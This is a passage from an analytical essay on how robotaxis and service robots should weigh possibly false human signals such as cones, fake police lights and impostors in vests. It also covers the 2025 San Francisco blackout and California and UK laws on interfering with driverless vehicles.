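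*A* is higher when a passenger is being threatened, because a needless stop then puts the passenger in danger. How much higher depends on the attack. In January 2026 a man punched the windows of Doug Fulop's Waymo, and Fulop thought he would have broken through if he had kept hitting the same one. The Star also describes an attack in Los Angeles, where five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo, banged on the windows for about five minutes and demanded that he open up. But Sorman-Nilsson felt safe behind the locked doors, and thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

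Raising *A* to 50 doesn't justify driving into an attacker. If a person is standing against the bumper, moving off could kill him, and *R* is far higher than 100. The higher threshold matters when the car has a clear way out and the only reason to stay is a doubtful signal, such as a cone the attacker put down.

A car can also reduce the harm instead of looking for more proof. If an officer seems to be waving it through a red light, it can check for crossing traffic and move off slowly. If that cuts *A* from 100 to 10, the threshold drops from 99% to 91%.

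### What a uniform is worth

Evidence changes *p* by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 that a signal is legitimate mean a probability of 75%. For each piece of evidence, the car asks how much more common it is among genuine signals than among false ones, and multiplies the odds by that ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | legitimate) / P(evidence | false).

In this form, the rule is to obey when the odds that the signal is legitimate exceed *A*/*R*. The machine should obey an order to stop if the odds are above 1 to 100, but an order to run a red light only if they are above 100 to 1.

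Suppose someone in a junction beckons a car through a red light, and half of the people who do this have the authority to, so the odds that the signal is legitimate start at 1 to 1.

| Evidence | Share of authorised people | Share of others | Ratio | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police uniform | 90% | 5% | 18 | 18 to 1 |
| Standing in the middle of the junction | 80% | 40% | 2 | 36 to 1 |
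| Other drivers obey | 90% | 30% | 3 | 108 to 1 |
| Patrol car with its lights on | 60% | 3% | 20 | 2,160 to 1 |
| City has reported a closure or power cut there | 40% | 10% | 4 | 8,640 to 1 |

The uniform and the position aren't enough for the car to go. Once it also sees other drivers obeying, the odds just pass 100 to 1 and it may go. If the person had no uniform, the first ratio would be 10% divided by 95%, or about 0.1, and the odds after three rows would be roughly 0.6 to 1. Those odds are far too low for running a red light but much higher than the car needs to slow down or wait.

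The multiplication is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. If other drivers are obeying only because they have seen the same uniform, their behaviour is no further evidence about the person wearing it, and the odds stay at 36 to 1.

In Antioch, California, an officer saw a red pickup truck flashing red and blue lights, which made other vehicles pull over. The driver was not a police officer, according to Contra Costa News' *Antioch police arrest man for impersonating officer with fake lights* (2025). A robotaxi that took the other vehicles' reaction as confirmation would have treated the same fake lights as two separate pieces of evidence.

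### Impostors

High-visibility vests are even easier to copy than police lights. In October 2025 thieves wearing a yellow vest and an orange one robbed the Louvre in Paris. They parked a truck with a freight lift beside the museum and put construction cones around it, according to the police statement quoted in ABC News' *Louvre Museum heist* (2025). Software that treated the vests, the cones and the lift as independent evidence would have rated the thieves almost certain to be workmen. But the thieves had chosen all three to pass as workmen, so together they were little more evidence than any one of them alone.

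The Irish Times' *Plotting an art heist?* (2025) gives other examples. In a 2015 burglary of a London safe-deposit company, one thief wore a fluorescent jacket with "Gas" on the back. Two men dressed as police officers robbed a Boston museum in 1990. Every driver in France must keep a high-visibility vest in the car, so a French robotaxi can infer very little from seeing one.

Most thieves want a disguise that gets them past people, but some impostors direct traffic, which is closer to what a robotaxi has to judge. In May 2026, Beverly Hills police arrested three men in less than 24 hours and accused them of posing as motorcycle officers and guiding drivers through heavy traffic (Hoodline's *Three Arrested in Beverly Hills for Posing as Motorcycle Officers* (2026)). In Florida, prosecutors charged a man with directing traffic on three occasions in a lookalike uniform. AP's *Florida man arrested,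 accused of impersonating an officer* lists a badge, a bullet-resistant vest, a BB gun and a helmet marked "Motor Officer".

Other suspects pulled over individual drivers. In January 2026 the driver of a pickup with a "Traffic Control" decal and flashing blue lights stopped a motorist in Everett, Washington (The Daily Herald, *Man arrested for allegedly impersonating a police officer in Everett*, 2026). Police in Arizona arrested a man accused of doing much the same on a Phoenix freeway, and thought he might have had other victims (Corrado, *Man impersonated officer, pulled over driver on I-17*, 2026). None of these accounts involves a driverless car. They show that people already own the necessary props, but the arrests are too few to indicate how common impostors are.

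A uniform becomes weaker evidence as more impostors wear one. In the example above, it multiplied the odds by 18 because only 5% of unauthorised people wore it. If pranksters learned that it worked on robotaxis and 45% of unauthorised people wore it, it would multiply the odds by only 2. The odds after three rows would then be 12 to 1, so the car would not run the red light for anybody with only that evidence, including real officers. But 12 to 1 is still more than a thousand times the odds the car needs to stop, so it would be no harder to block.

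Calling the emergency number is a better way to check a police stop than looking at the lights. When a Ford Explorer flashed blue and white lights at a motorist on a Baltimore freeway in May 2026, he kept driving and called the number, and police arrested the other driver (Maryland State Police (2026)). Antioch's police likewise tell drivers that a dispatcher can confirm whether an officer is real. A robotaxi's remote agent could make the same call, but the car should pull over with its doors locked in the meantime rather than keep driving, because most people who flash police lights are police.

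### Orders with a digital signature

Police and road crews could send their orders by radio as well as by hand signals. A transmitter in a patrol car would attach a digital signature, a code that only someone with the police force's secret key can produce but that any car can check. If the signed message included the place and time, cars could reject a recording of it played back at another junction the next day.

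A signature is excellent evidence that an order is genuine. Suppose that police sign 30% of their orders and that 0.1% of false orders carry a signature because somebody has stolen a transmitter. A signature then multiplies the odds that the order is genuine by 300. A missing signature lowers those odds by only about 30%, since most genuine orders don't have one either.

The more consistently police sign their orders, the more a missing signature would count against a genuine officer. If police signed 99% of their orders, a missing signature would divide the odds by about 100, so the 108 to 1 odds that the officer is genuine would drop to roughly 1 to 1. A genuine officer's signature could be missing because the transmitter has a flat battery or because the officer has just run from a crash. The car should still stop for that officer, because stopping needs so little evidence, but it wouldn't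 drive through a red light on the officer's order. Operators should therefore never treat a missing signature as a reason to ignore an order to stop.

Craig Jackson, a psychologist quoted by The Irish Times, suggests a cheaper form of authentication, a scannable code on the vest that shows whether the wearer is allowed on the site. He doubts it would help much, because people don't notice anyone in a vest. That objection doesn't apply to a car, which could scan every vest it saw. But a thief could photograph a printed code and put it on his own vest, so the code would have to change often or include a place and time that the car could check.

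Knowing who sent a message also doesn't guarantee that the car can act on it. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers already send robotaxi companies messages about areas to avoid. On 20 December 2025 they sent one at 5.32 pm for a fire near Grant Avenue, and another five minutes later. A Waymo still blocked a fire crew on the avenue, and at 5.53 a dispatcher was on hold with the company, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. It's unclear from the filing whether the car was already stuck when the first message went out.

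### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. The power cut tested what robotaxis do when many of them need human advice at once.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Asking makes sense for a single car, because a short delay does little harm and a wrong guess could cause a crash. But when many signals go dark together, many cars ask at once. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog that added to the congestion.

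Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. The company suspended service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

More than 96% of those stops ended when the car drove on by itself. That is reassuring about the driving software but less so about the traffic, because a car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes before driving on would still count towards the 96%, and Waymo didn't publish how long the stops lasted. The total also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Staff had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026).

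City records give some idea of the harm, though the workers who collected them had more urgent things to do. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The busiest hours were 6 to 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. In seven incidents, Waymos blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

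The city's dispatchers couldn't get through either. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, spending a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it apparently on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, so a remote agent who called them to check an officer's identity would have had to wait too.

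A small shortage of agents can cause long delays. Suppose agents can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. The queue grows by five a minute, so after 55 minutes, roughly the time from the surge to the suspension, 275 cars are waiting and the next car will wait almost 14 minutes. A real queue would grow more slowly as it lengthened, because waiting cars send no new requests.

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests how management might have failed, though he labels this speculation. The company may have sorted and assigned requests badly, which can cause worse delays than a shortage of agents alone. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular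 cars first. Smith adds that the cars may have rejected agents' advice, and that a wider loss of wireless service would have cut them off from agents.

Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that its cars ask less often. The mark raises each car's prior odds that a signal that appears dark really is dark. It could reasonably also raise the odds that a person directing traffic has the authority to do so, since police had to take over junctions that day, though volunteers may also step in during a blackout.

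It is hard to judge whether Waymo now has enough agents. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, according to SFCTA, although in February Waymo had published a figure of about 70 agents for 3,000 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of those agents work in the Philippines, while a specially trained team in the United States deals with police and collisions. If only that team can judge whether an American officer is genuine, well under 70 people are available for the hardest requests.

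Remote staff also decide when to give a stranger control of the car. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls to them. An impostor given the controls could steal the car, so remote staff should look for strong evidence first, such as a fire engine in view or a dispatcher's confirmation. On the day of the blackout, hundreds of cars needed the company's attention at the same time as the firefighters who most needed its help.

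### Obeying for a limited time

A car that can't reach an agent needs something to do besides wait. One approach is to stop immediately when it receives a doubtful order to stop, then review the order as time passes.

The decision should depend on the harm from waiting longer, not on the minutes already lost, which the car can't get back. That harm usually grows as traffic builds up behind. Suppose that *A* rises from 1 to 20 as a queue forms, while *R* stays at 100. The threshold for staying put then rises from 1% to 17%. If the car can go round the cone at walking pace, ready to stop, *R* may fall to 10, which raises the threshold to 67%. The car could then pass a lone cone on an open street after a few minutes, but it should still wait behind a row of patrol cars with flashing lights, where *p* is close to 100%.

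The right response depends on the car telling a false signal from a legitimate one. Waymo's November 2026 recall concerned cars that might not stay stopped for an officer, and a simple timer that let the car move off after a set wait would create the same fault by design. When the time runs out, the car should look for new evidence about the signal or a safer place to wait, and move on only if the evidence allows it.

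The limit should apply to actions as well as time. A car can slow down, stop or pull over on weak evidence, but it shouldn't cross a solid barrier, enter a closed lane or follow a stranger's directions into an alley. Colledanchise proposes a monitor that would help detect this kind of misdirection by checking whether a robot reaches its destination within a set time. It would raise an alarm if thieves kept moving boxes to steer the robot towards an ambush, even though each detour looked reasonable. Ordinary delays would also set it off, so the alarm should call a person and not change the robot's rules.

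None of this frees a car with obstacles on every side. Time limits also work best against people who leave, because a prankster who stays can put down a fresh cone whenever the car starts to move.

### Remembering where the pranks happen

An operator could also record false signals and trust signals less in places where false ones are common. The arithmetic makes this less promising for orders to stop.

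Suppose an operator starts with no opinion about whether cones on a particular corner are genuine, and the next *n* cones there are all pranks. A standard estimate of the chance that the following one is genuine is 1/(*n* + 2). After 30 pranks, about as many as the egg attacks in Denver, that chance is still 3%, which is above the 1% threshold for stopping, so the car should stop again. It should ignore the next cone only after about 100 pranks in a row, and doing so would endanger the first worker to put out a real one.

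A corner's bad record is more useful for decisions that don't put anyone at risk. An operator can send cars down another street, keep a crew nearby, or have an agent look at the video as soon as a cone appears. The operator can also keep more specific evidence. A cone that somebody has just taken out of a silver Toyota Corolla parked across the lane is much more suspicious than one that is simply on the same corner.

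Records can also be wrong. If a crew never reports back, a genuine closure may be recorded as a prank. Remembering individual people would require recognising them, for example by their faces, which would confirm many residents' worst suspicions about the cameras.

### Should a machine obey people it cannot identify?

All these designs check who is giving an order or estimate how likely it is to be genuine. Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication is not enough, because a robot on a public street or in a disaster zone may need to follow instructions from a stranger. They conclude that the robot must decide whether an instruction is appropriate, given its own state, its surroundings and its mission.

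The argument is right about passers-by but too pessimistic about officials. Drivers obey officers they have never met because a police force vouches for those officers, and the force can do the same for a car by using a digital signature. A car would need to recognise a few thousand public bodies, not every officer in the country. But no public body vouches for a neighbour who shouts that a bridge has collapsed, and any system that responds only to registered people will ignore him.

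Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tested how useful strangers' help could be to a robot on a Sydney university campus. They drove a mock delivery robot by remote control up to a puddle with leaves in it and made it act unsure. A pair of lenses flipped open, and anyone who looked inside could read about the problem and answer aloud. In some sessions the robot also waved a flag or beeped.

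People stepped in to help the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours, during which an estimated 13,000 people passed, based on the researchers' counts of foot traffic. Somebody spoke to the robot in 23 cases, often to tell it it was safe to go. Four people cleared the path and two pushed the robot forward. Of the 21 people interviewed who had noticed the robot but walked on, nine hadn't realised it needed help, and five others thought they shouldn't interfere with somebody else's property.

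So strangers can supply information that a robot lacks, but an operator can't count on a stranger being there. The puddle was safe to cross, so the advice was good, but the study wasn't designed to measure how often people would lie. The stakes were also low, since a delivery robot that is wrongly told to go may get wet. A car at a railway crossing should have much better evidence before it acts on the same words.

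Judging whether an instruction is appropriate isn't enough either. The traffic can look the same when an officer has good reason to wave a car through a red light and when a prankster does it recklessly. Attackers can also manipulate the judgement itself. In one of Burbano and colleagues' simulations, a "safe to land" sign sent a drone to a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

The decision rule suggests how to combine the two approaches. A machine should accept an order to be more cautious from almost anyone, because a false one does little harm. Before obeying an order that removes a protection, such as a red light or a locked door, it should require proof of who is asking and check that the action is safe.

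### Who may give orders to a general-purpose robot

A general-purpose robot has more ways to do harm than a car, because it can carry things, open doors and touch people. It also meets more kinds of people who may expect it to do what they ask. Its owner may be a care home, for example, while its user is a resident it helps out of bed. Officials and strangers may give it orders too.

Chang and colleagues tested conflicts between a user's order and text in the scene. They point to the AI Agent Standards Initiative at NIST, the US standards institute, as an emerging effort to build trust into whole systems instead of relying on the model. Dividing people into four groups goes further than their experiments, and the powers in this table are a proposal, not an existing standard.

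| Person | May order | May not order |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Where the robot may go, whom it serves and which jobs it may do | Removal of safety limits or of other people's power to stop it |
| User | Jobs within the owner's limits, and an end to any contact with the user's own body | Jobs that the owner has ruled out, or harm to anyone |
| Official | A halt, or a move out of the way, and more once somebody has confirmed the official's identity | Handing over property or opening a home on the strength of a uniform alone |
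| Stranger | A stop, or a step back if the space behind is clear | A new job, a new destination, or handing anything over |

Owners' orders rank below the safety limits because an authorized order can still be unsafe. Colledanchise recommends a similar hierarchy. In his example, a rule to stop when the robot overheats overrides a rule to recharge, which overrides the user's tasks. He would prevent users from changing or even seeing the protective rules. Hiding them seems a mistake in a public place, because bystanders can use "stop" only if they know that it works.

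A robot should treat a stranger's shouted "stop" like the emergency button on an escalator, which anybody may press. The stranger may have seen a child's hand in a door that the robot is about to close. If *A* is 1 and *R* is 100, the robot should stop even if 98 out of 100 such shouts are jokes. It shouldn't spend time working out whose voice it heard, even though it will sometimes stop unnecessarily for a voice on television.

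A robot sometimes has to keep moving briefly to stop safely. One that is halfway through lifting a patient should lower the patient to the bed, and one that is crossing a road should get to the kerb. Designers would have to define a safe stopping state for each job, much as they define a minimal risk condition for a driverless car.

The word would also give hecklers a way to block a robot from across the street. The robot can limit the delay by pausing only long enough to check for people and hazards, then continuing slowly. If somebody keeps shouting, it can move out of the way and call its owner. A persistent heckler will still make it late, because it should pause at each new shout in case that one is real.

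A robot needs stronger evidence before it obeys a stranger who says "Give me that bag." If the order is false, the user loses the bag, whereas a stranger with a genuine claim to it can usually wait for the user to confirm. With *A* at 100 and *R* at 1, the robot should hand the bag over only if it is 99% sure, and a stranger's word can't make it that sure. The robot can still use information from a stranger, for example by checking the bag if he says it is leaking.

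Impostors are a greater danger to robots in the home. Criminals in the Netherlands have dressed as police officers, told art collectors that burglars were planning a raid, and offered to store their paintings at a police station. At least one collector handed art over, according to an expert quoted by The Irish Times. A household robot that receives such a request should contact its owner and call the police on their public number, not one the visitor supplies.

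One exception would be a firefighter who asks the robot to open the door because the building is on fire. People could die if the robot refuses, so *R* might be 1,000 against an *A* of 100, and the threshold falls to 9%. A uniform and a sounding smoke alarm would probably be enough. A burglar might set off the alarm first, so the robot should also check for smoke or heat, as long as checking wouldn't delay opening the door in a real fire.

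## What the law forbids bystanders and requires of operators

Most of what bystanders do to driverless machines was a crime long before the machines existed. The older laws work well when somebody breaks a window or threatens a passenger, but they are hard to apply when somebody stops an empty car with a cone and doesn't damage it.

### Which offences fit which acts

California has had more of these incidents than most places, so the table lists its offences as a rough guide. Other American states have similar offences under different names.

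| Act | Closest offence | Main difficulty for a prosecutor |
|---|---|---|
| Smashing a window or slashing a tyre | Vandalism, which can be a felony from $400 of damage | Finding the person |
| Putting a cone on a car's bonnet | Tampering with a vehicle | Showing that a cone resting on a car is tampering |
| Setting cones around a car | Displaying an unofficial traffic device | The penalty is minor |
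| Standing in front of a car | Maliciously obstructing a person's free movement | An empty car has no person in it |
| Trapping or threatening a passenger | False imprisonment, criminal threats | Showing that the passenger couldn't safely leave, or was in lasting fear |
| Putting stickers on a stop sign | Defacing an official traffic device | Finding the person |
| Directing cars in a fake police uniform | Impersonating an officer | A plain yellow vest isn't a police uniform |

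Putting a cone on the bonnet of an empty robotaxi doesn't clearly fit any of these offences. It isn't vandalism, because the car isn't damaged. A prosecutor could argue that the cone obstructed drivers stuck behind the car, but on a quiet street there may not be any. Denver's prosecutors used similar reasoning when they declined to charge the man with the eggs.

English law has less of a gap here. The Highways Act 1980 makes it an offence to wilfully obstruct free passage along a highway without lawful authority or excuse, whether or not anyone is in the blocked vehicle.

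An operator can also sue in American courts for trespass to chattels, which means interference with somebody else's movable property, but it normally has to show harm or a substantial loss of use. If a robotaxi earns $30 an hour (an invented figure), a ten-minute coning costs the operator $5 in lost earnings, and no company would go to court over that. A court order to stop would be more useful than damages against somebody who does it 30 times, because a person who ignores the order can go to jail.

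The choice of offence matters most when somebody is in the car. San Francisco police classed the attack on Sherman Watson's Waymo as a property offence, so they couldn't seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo pressed charges, even though Watson was the one in danger and the company's main loss was a windscreen. If the police had treated the attack as false imprisonment or a criminal threat, Watson would have been the victim, and the investigation might not have depended on Waymo.

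### Arrests, charges and lawsuits

Reports of arrests are easier to find than reports of how the cases ended. Of the robotaxi cases described so far, San Francisco's case against Walker Reed Quinn has the most detailed charges, with four counts of vandalism. In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man after a bystander filmed him attacking a Waymo in East Hollywood. MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) said he faced possible vandalism charges.

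Wired reported in 2024 that Waymo had also sued two people in San Francisco, accusing one of slashing the tyres of more than a dozen of its cars and the other of driving a Tesla into one. Such suits can recover repair costs only from defendants who have money, though they may discourage others.

Prosecutors usually need the operator's help, and operators don't always want a prosecution. Serve calls the police only when the situation is dangerous, but Starship reported the painting of robots in Sheffield, and Waymo reported some of the eggings in Denver.

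Serve's policy makes sense for a company whose robots survive most kicks. Reporting every kick would take staff time and produce few arrests. But the policy also means the police may never hear about someone who kicks a robot every week.

Waymo can act quickly when it thinks the danger is serious. Tom's Hardware's *Waymo robotaxi calls cops on riders handling loaded AR-style ghost gun* describes how the company alerted San Francisco police about young passengers with an untraceable rifle, and officers stopped the car and arrested them. That case involved riders, whom Waymo could observe inside its own car, but a passenger attacked by someone outside would presumably also want the company to alert police quickly.

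### What the cameras are worth to the police

Footage from a robot has helped to convict people. In 2023 the technology site 404 Media reported that Serve had given Los Angeles police video from a robot that two people had tried to steal, and that both were convicted. In 2025 it reported that the same police force had published Waymo footage of a hit-and-run by another car. The Waymo was not involved in the hit-and-run, and its footage also showed everyone else on the street.

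Cameras don't guarantee an arrest, even of a passenger. In January 2026 a burglar rode a Waymo to and from a yoga studio in San Francisco. The car had 29 cameras (Hughes, 2026, *Burglary Suspect Makes A Clean Getaway In A Waymo*), but nearly six months later police still had no suspect, according to TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026). If police can't find a passenger, a stranger who puts a cone on a car and walks off has little reason to fear arrest.

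California's rules for driverless cars give people on the street few privacy protections. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2026 regulations from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires a company either to tell passengers what personal information the car collects beyond what it needs for safe driving, or to anonymize it. Pedestrians filmed by the car get no such notice.

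The same regulations also do little to help victims of attacks. A car must record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. But people pounding on a stationary car may not count as a collision, so the company may not have to keep any data from such an attack.

A fairer arrangement would treat video of attacks on the car differently from video of other events it happens to record. Operators could promise to keep video of an attack and release it to the passenger and the police, since an attacker has little claim to privacy while breaking a window. Police should need a warrant for the other footage, and operators should publish how often they hand it over. Otherwise robotaxis become roaming police cameras, which some of the vandals say they already are.

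### Laws written for these machines

American states began to pass laws on delivery robots in 2017, mostly to allow the robots on sidewalks. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows robots weighing up to 550 pounds without cargo to travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas, and requires them to yield to pedestrians. That requirement doesn't necessarily give pedestrians the right to hold a robot in place, and police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin for blocking one.

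California's main new laws in 2025 and 2026 dealt with operators' duties to the public. American states don't seem to have created a prominent offence of interfering with an automated vehicle. The United Kingdom has gone further by adding to two older offences.

The broader of the two is in the *Road Traffic Act 1988*. In England and Wales, it is a crime to put something on a road, or to interfere with a vehicle or with traffic equipment, if all of these are true:

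- The person does it intentionally.
- The person has no lawful authority or reasonable cause.
- A reasonable person would find it obvious that the act risks injury or serious damage to property.

Traffic equipment includes signs, barriers and anything else that a highway authority has lawfully placed on or near a road. Courts presume that an object was lawfully placed unless someone proves otherwise, so if a prankster takes cones from a roadworks site, the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the crew had permission to put them there.

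Prosecutors don't have to show that the act caused a crash. *Director of Public Prosecutions v D* (National Archives) concerns a road sign on a carriageway and a car that spun into a tree. Tyre marks suggested that the driver had swerved violently, which could have supported an argument that the sign contributed to the crash, but the court held that the prosecution didn't need to prove that it did. This helps prosecutors in cases involving driverless cars, because explaining why the software made a car swerve could take months of expert evidence.

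The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds a more serious version. It applies if somebody commits the existing offence and this causes an authorised automated vehicle to commit a traffic infraction that kills or seriously injures another person. The maximum sentence is 14 years, twice that for the existing offence. As of May 2026, the government had not brought this section into force.

The middle condition narrows the new offence considerably. Suppose someone covers a stop sign with stickers, and an automated car drives through the junction and hits a cyclist. The new offence applies because the car has committed an infraction. Now suppose someone drops a cone in front of the car, it brakes hard, and a motorcyclist behind runs into it and dies. The car may have broken no traffic rule by braking, in which case the new offence doesn't apply, although the older one still might.

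Another change has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* (2026). It was already an offence to tamper with a vehicle's brakes or other mechanism without good reason. The act now defines "mechanism" to include software, and equipment that lets something other than a person in the vehicle control its motion. Covering a robotaxi's lidar is therefore now much more clearly an offence. Putting a cone on the road in front of the car still isn't tampering, because nobody has touched the mechanism.

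### Police notices without a fine

For years, police in California had nobody to ticket when a driverless car ran a red light. CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024) traces the bill that addressed this. Earlier versions would have had officers cite the manufacturer, but the version that passed created a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead.

Officers have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026. A notice records the alleged violation, when and where it happened, and the car's number plate. The officer can leave the notice with the registration papers in the car. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, or 24 hours if the officer marks the case as dangerous.

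The statute sets no fine. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute what happened. Critics cited by Land Line, a trucking magazine, pointed out that the law didn't specify what would happen to a company that received a notice, or to one that failed to pass it on.

The department's regulations partly address them. The department may respond to a notice by demanding an explanation, including the software version and video. A company that breaks any of the regulations, including the duty to pass on notices, can lose its permit after 30 days' warning.

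Koopman told ABC7 News that even a ticket for several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company. He thinks what happens afterward matters more, and that keeping count might be enough to motivate the company. He is probably right about the money. But a public count of notices would put more pressure on a company than one that only the department can see, and AB 1777 requires companies to send the notices to the department but doesn't require anyone to publish them.

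### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to clear out

Since July, the same law has required each company running driverless cars to staff a dedicated telephone line for emergency workers and answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice link, so that a firefighter standing beside it can reach a person within 30 seconds. Whoever answers must know what the car is doing and be able to immobilise it, let the firefighter move it, or move it as directed.

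Under this rule, San Francisco's dispatchers would have waited at most 15 and a half minutes in total for Waymo to answer their 31 calls during the December 2025 blackout. Waymo should be able to meet the rule even in a crisis, since 31 calls in an evening are few compared with the requests from its cars.

The regulations require operators to give passengers a way to talk to remote staff when they are in danger, but set no time limit for answering. Amina V. reached support only after the men blocking her car had left. Extending the 30-second limit to passengers who press an emergency button would require operators to have some extra staff, but it would shorten the wait for help, which is one of the worst features of these attacks.

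Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can also order automated vehicles to leave or avoid an area by sending an emergency geofencing message. According to Counsel Stack's text of the statute, the message identifies the area and is sent by commonly available means. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet accordingly, and must keep its cars away for as long as the official specifies.

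The two-minute deadline is only for issuing the direction, so it doesn't guarantee an empty street. Somebody would still need to move a car that was already stuck, as one may have been near Grant Avenue on the night of the blackout.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that a company whose cars enter a closed zone may have its permit restricted or suspended. This gives companies a strong reason to obey every closure message quickly, including false ones. Someone who sent a convincing fake could clear robotaxis from a whole district.

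The regulations leave room to prevent this with digital credentials. An agency that wants to send such messages first notifies the company, which then has 30 business days to supply whatever the agency needs to begin, and the credentials could be included. An official who has never registered could still telephone, because obeying a false order to avoid a street usually does less harm than ignoring a real one.

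### When the state takes a company off the road

The department's strongest tool is its control over permits. It can limit a company's fleet size, hours, area or types of road, and can do so immediately if the cars pose an "imminent hazard". It cited such a hazard when it banned Waymo from freeways (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

A company may ask for a hearing within five days of an immediate restriction, and the department must hold one within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in place meanwhile, and to get it lifted, the company must show how it has dealt with the problem. The department may also immediately suspend cars whose driving system is under an open federal recall. It could perhaps have used that power against Waymo in November, but it chose the narrower freeway ban.

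These rules deal mainly with cars that disobey real signals, and much less with cars that obey false ones. Companies must certify that their cars meet industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks and "false vehicle control commands", but the context suggests that this requirement is about hacking rather than tricks such as wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it.

A company must certify that its system is designed to follow traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the people in the car or other road users. Under this exception, a robotaxi with a clear way out could cross a solid line to get its passengers away from an attacker. The exception doesn't let the car push through a person, and it doesn't require the company to program an escape.

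### Who has to come and move the car

Before autumn 2026, California law didn't require companies to send anyone to free a stuck driverless car. Writing for an association of the state's cities, Conklin (2026) complained in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that this could leave local emergency crews to deal with stalled cars themselves.

The bill Conklin supported, SB 1246, became law on 30 September 2026. A California State Assembly analysis of the June version describes local incident technicians, with department guidelines on how quickly they should arrive. It also describes either a manual override in each car or remote staff who can put the car in neutral so people can push it.

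According to CalMatters' summary, the bill would also require companies to report their technicians' response times every quarter, along with data on obstructions and immobilised cars, and the department would publish summary statistics. These would be much more useful if they counted cones and blockades separately from breakdowns, because they could then provide the first public count of how often people stop robotaxis and how long the cars stay stuck.

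A violation wouldn't be a crime, but a city attorney or county counsel could sue over it, which would give cities some leverage of their own. When Waymos made San Francisco's traffic jams worse on 4 July, the mayor took the matter to the state, Barmann reports.

### Should blocking a machine carry a special penalty?

A special offence would close the gap for empty cars, and prosecutors would no longer have to argue that placing a cone on a car is tampering. It could also account for one person stopping many cars. But harsher sentences will achieve little while most people who block cars face no charge. In the earlier example, doubling the punishment would lower the chance of punishment needed for deterrence from 2% to 1%, which is still too high if the real chance is close to zero.

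The San Francisco activists called coning the cars a protest, and they had a serious complaint about cars that obstructed fire crews. American courts protect political speech on the street but have long held that protesters have no general right to block traffic. English courts are somewhat more lenient. In *DPP v Ziegler* (2021), which concerned people who had blocked a road to an arms fair, the UK Supreme Court held that even deliberate obstruction can have a lawful excuse if it is a proportionate form of protest. Courts consider how long the obstruction lasts, how many people it affects and whether there is another route.

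By that test, someone who leaves a cone on an empty car on a quiet street for ten minutes has a reasonable claim to leniency. Whether the person calls it protest hardly matters if a passenger is inside or the car is blocking an ambulance. A sensible law would therefore make the penalty depend on the danger. Deliberately immobilising an empty driverless vehicle could carry a modest fine, with much heavier penalties for trapping a passenger or creating an obvious risk of injury.

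Any such law needs an exception for people with a good reason, like the one in the British offence. Someone who steps in front of a robotaxi to protect a child, as a vendor at the Denver farmers' market might have had to, shouldn't have to depend on a prosecutor's leniency.

If a bystander is fined for stopping a robotaxi, but the owner of a robotaxi that drives past a school bus gets only a notice, people will reasonably conclude that the law unfairly favours the machine. The notice may eventually cost the company far more than the bystander's fine if it contributes to a restriction like the freeway ban, but few bystanders will know that. California could remove most of the objection by fining the company as well.
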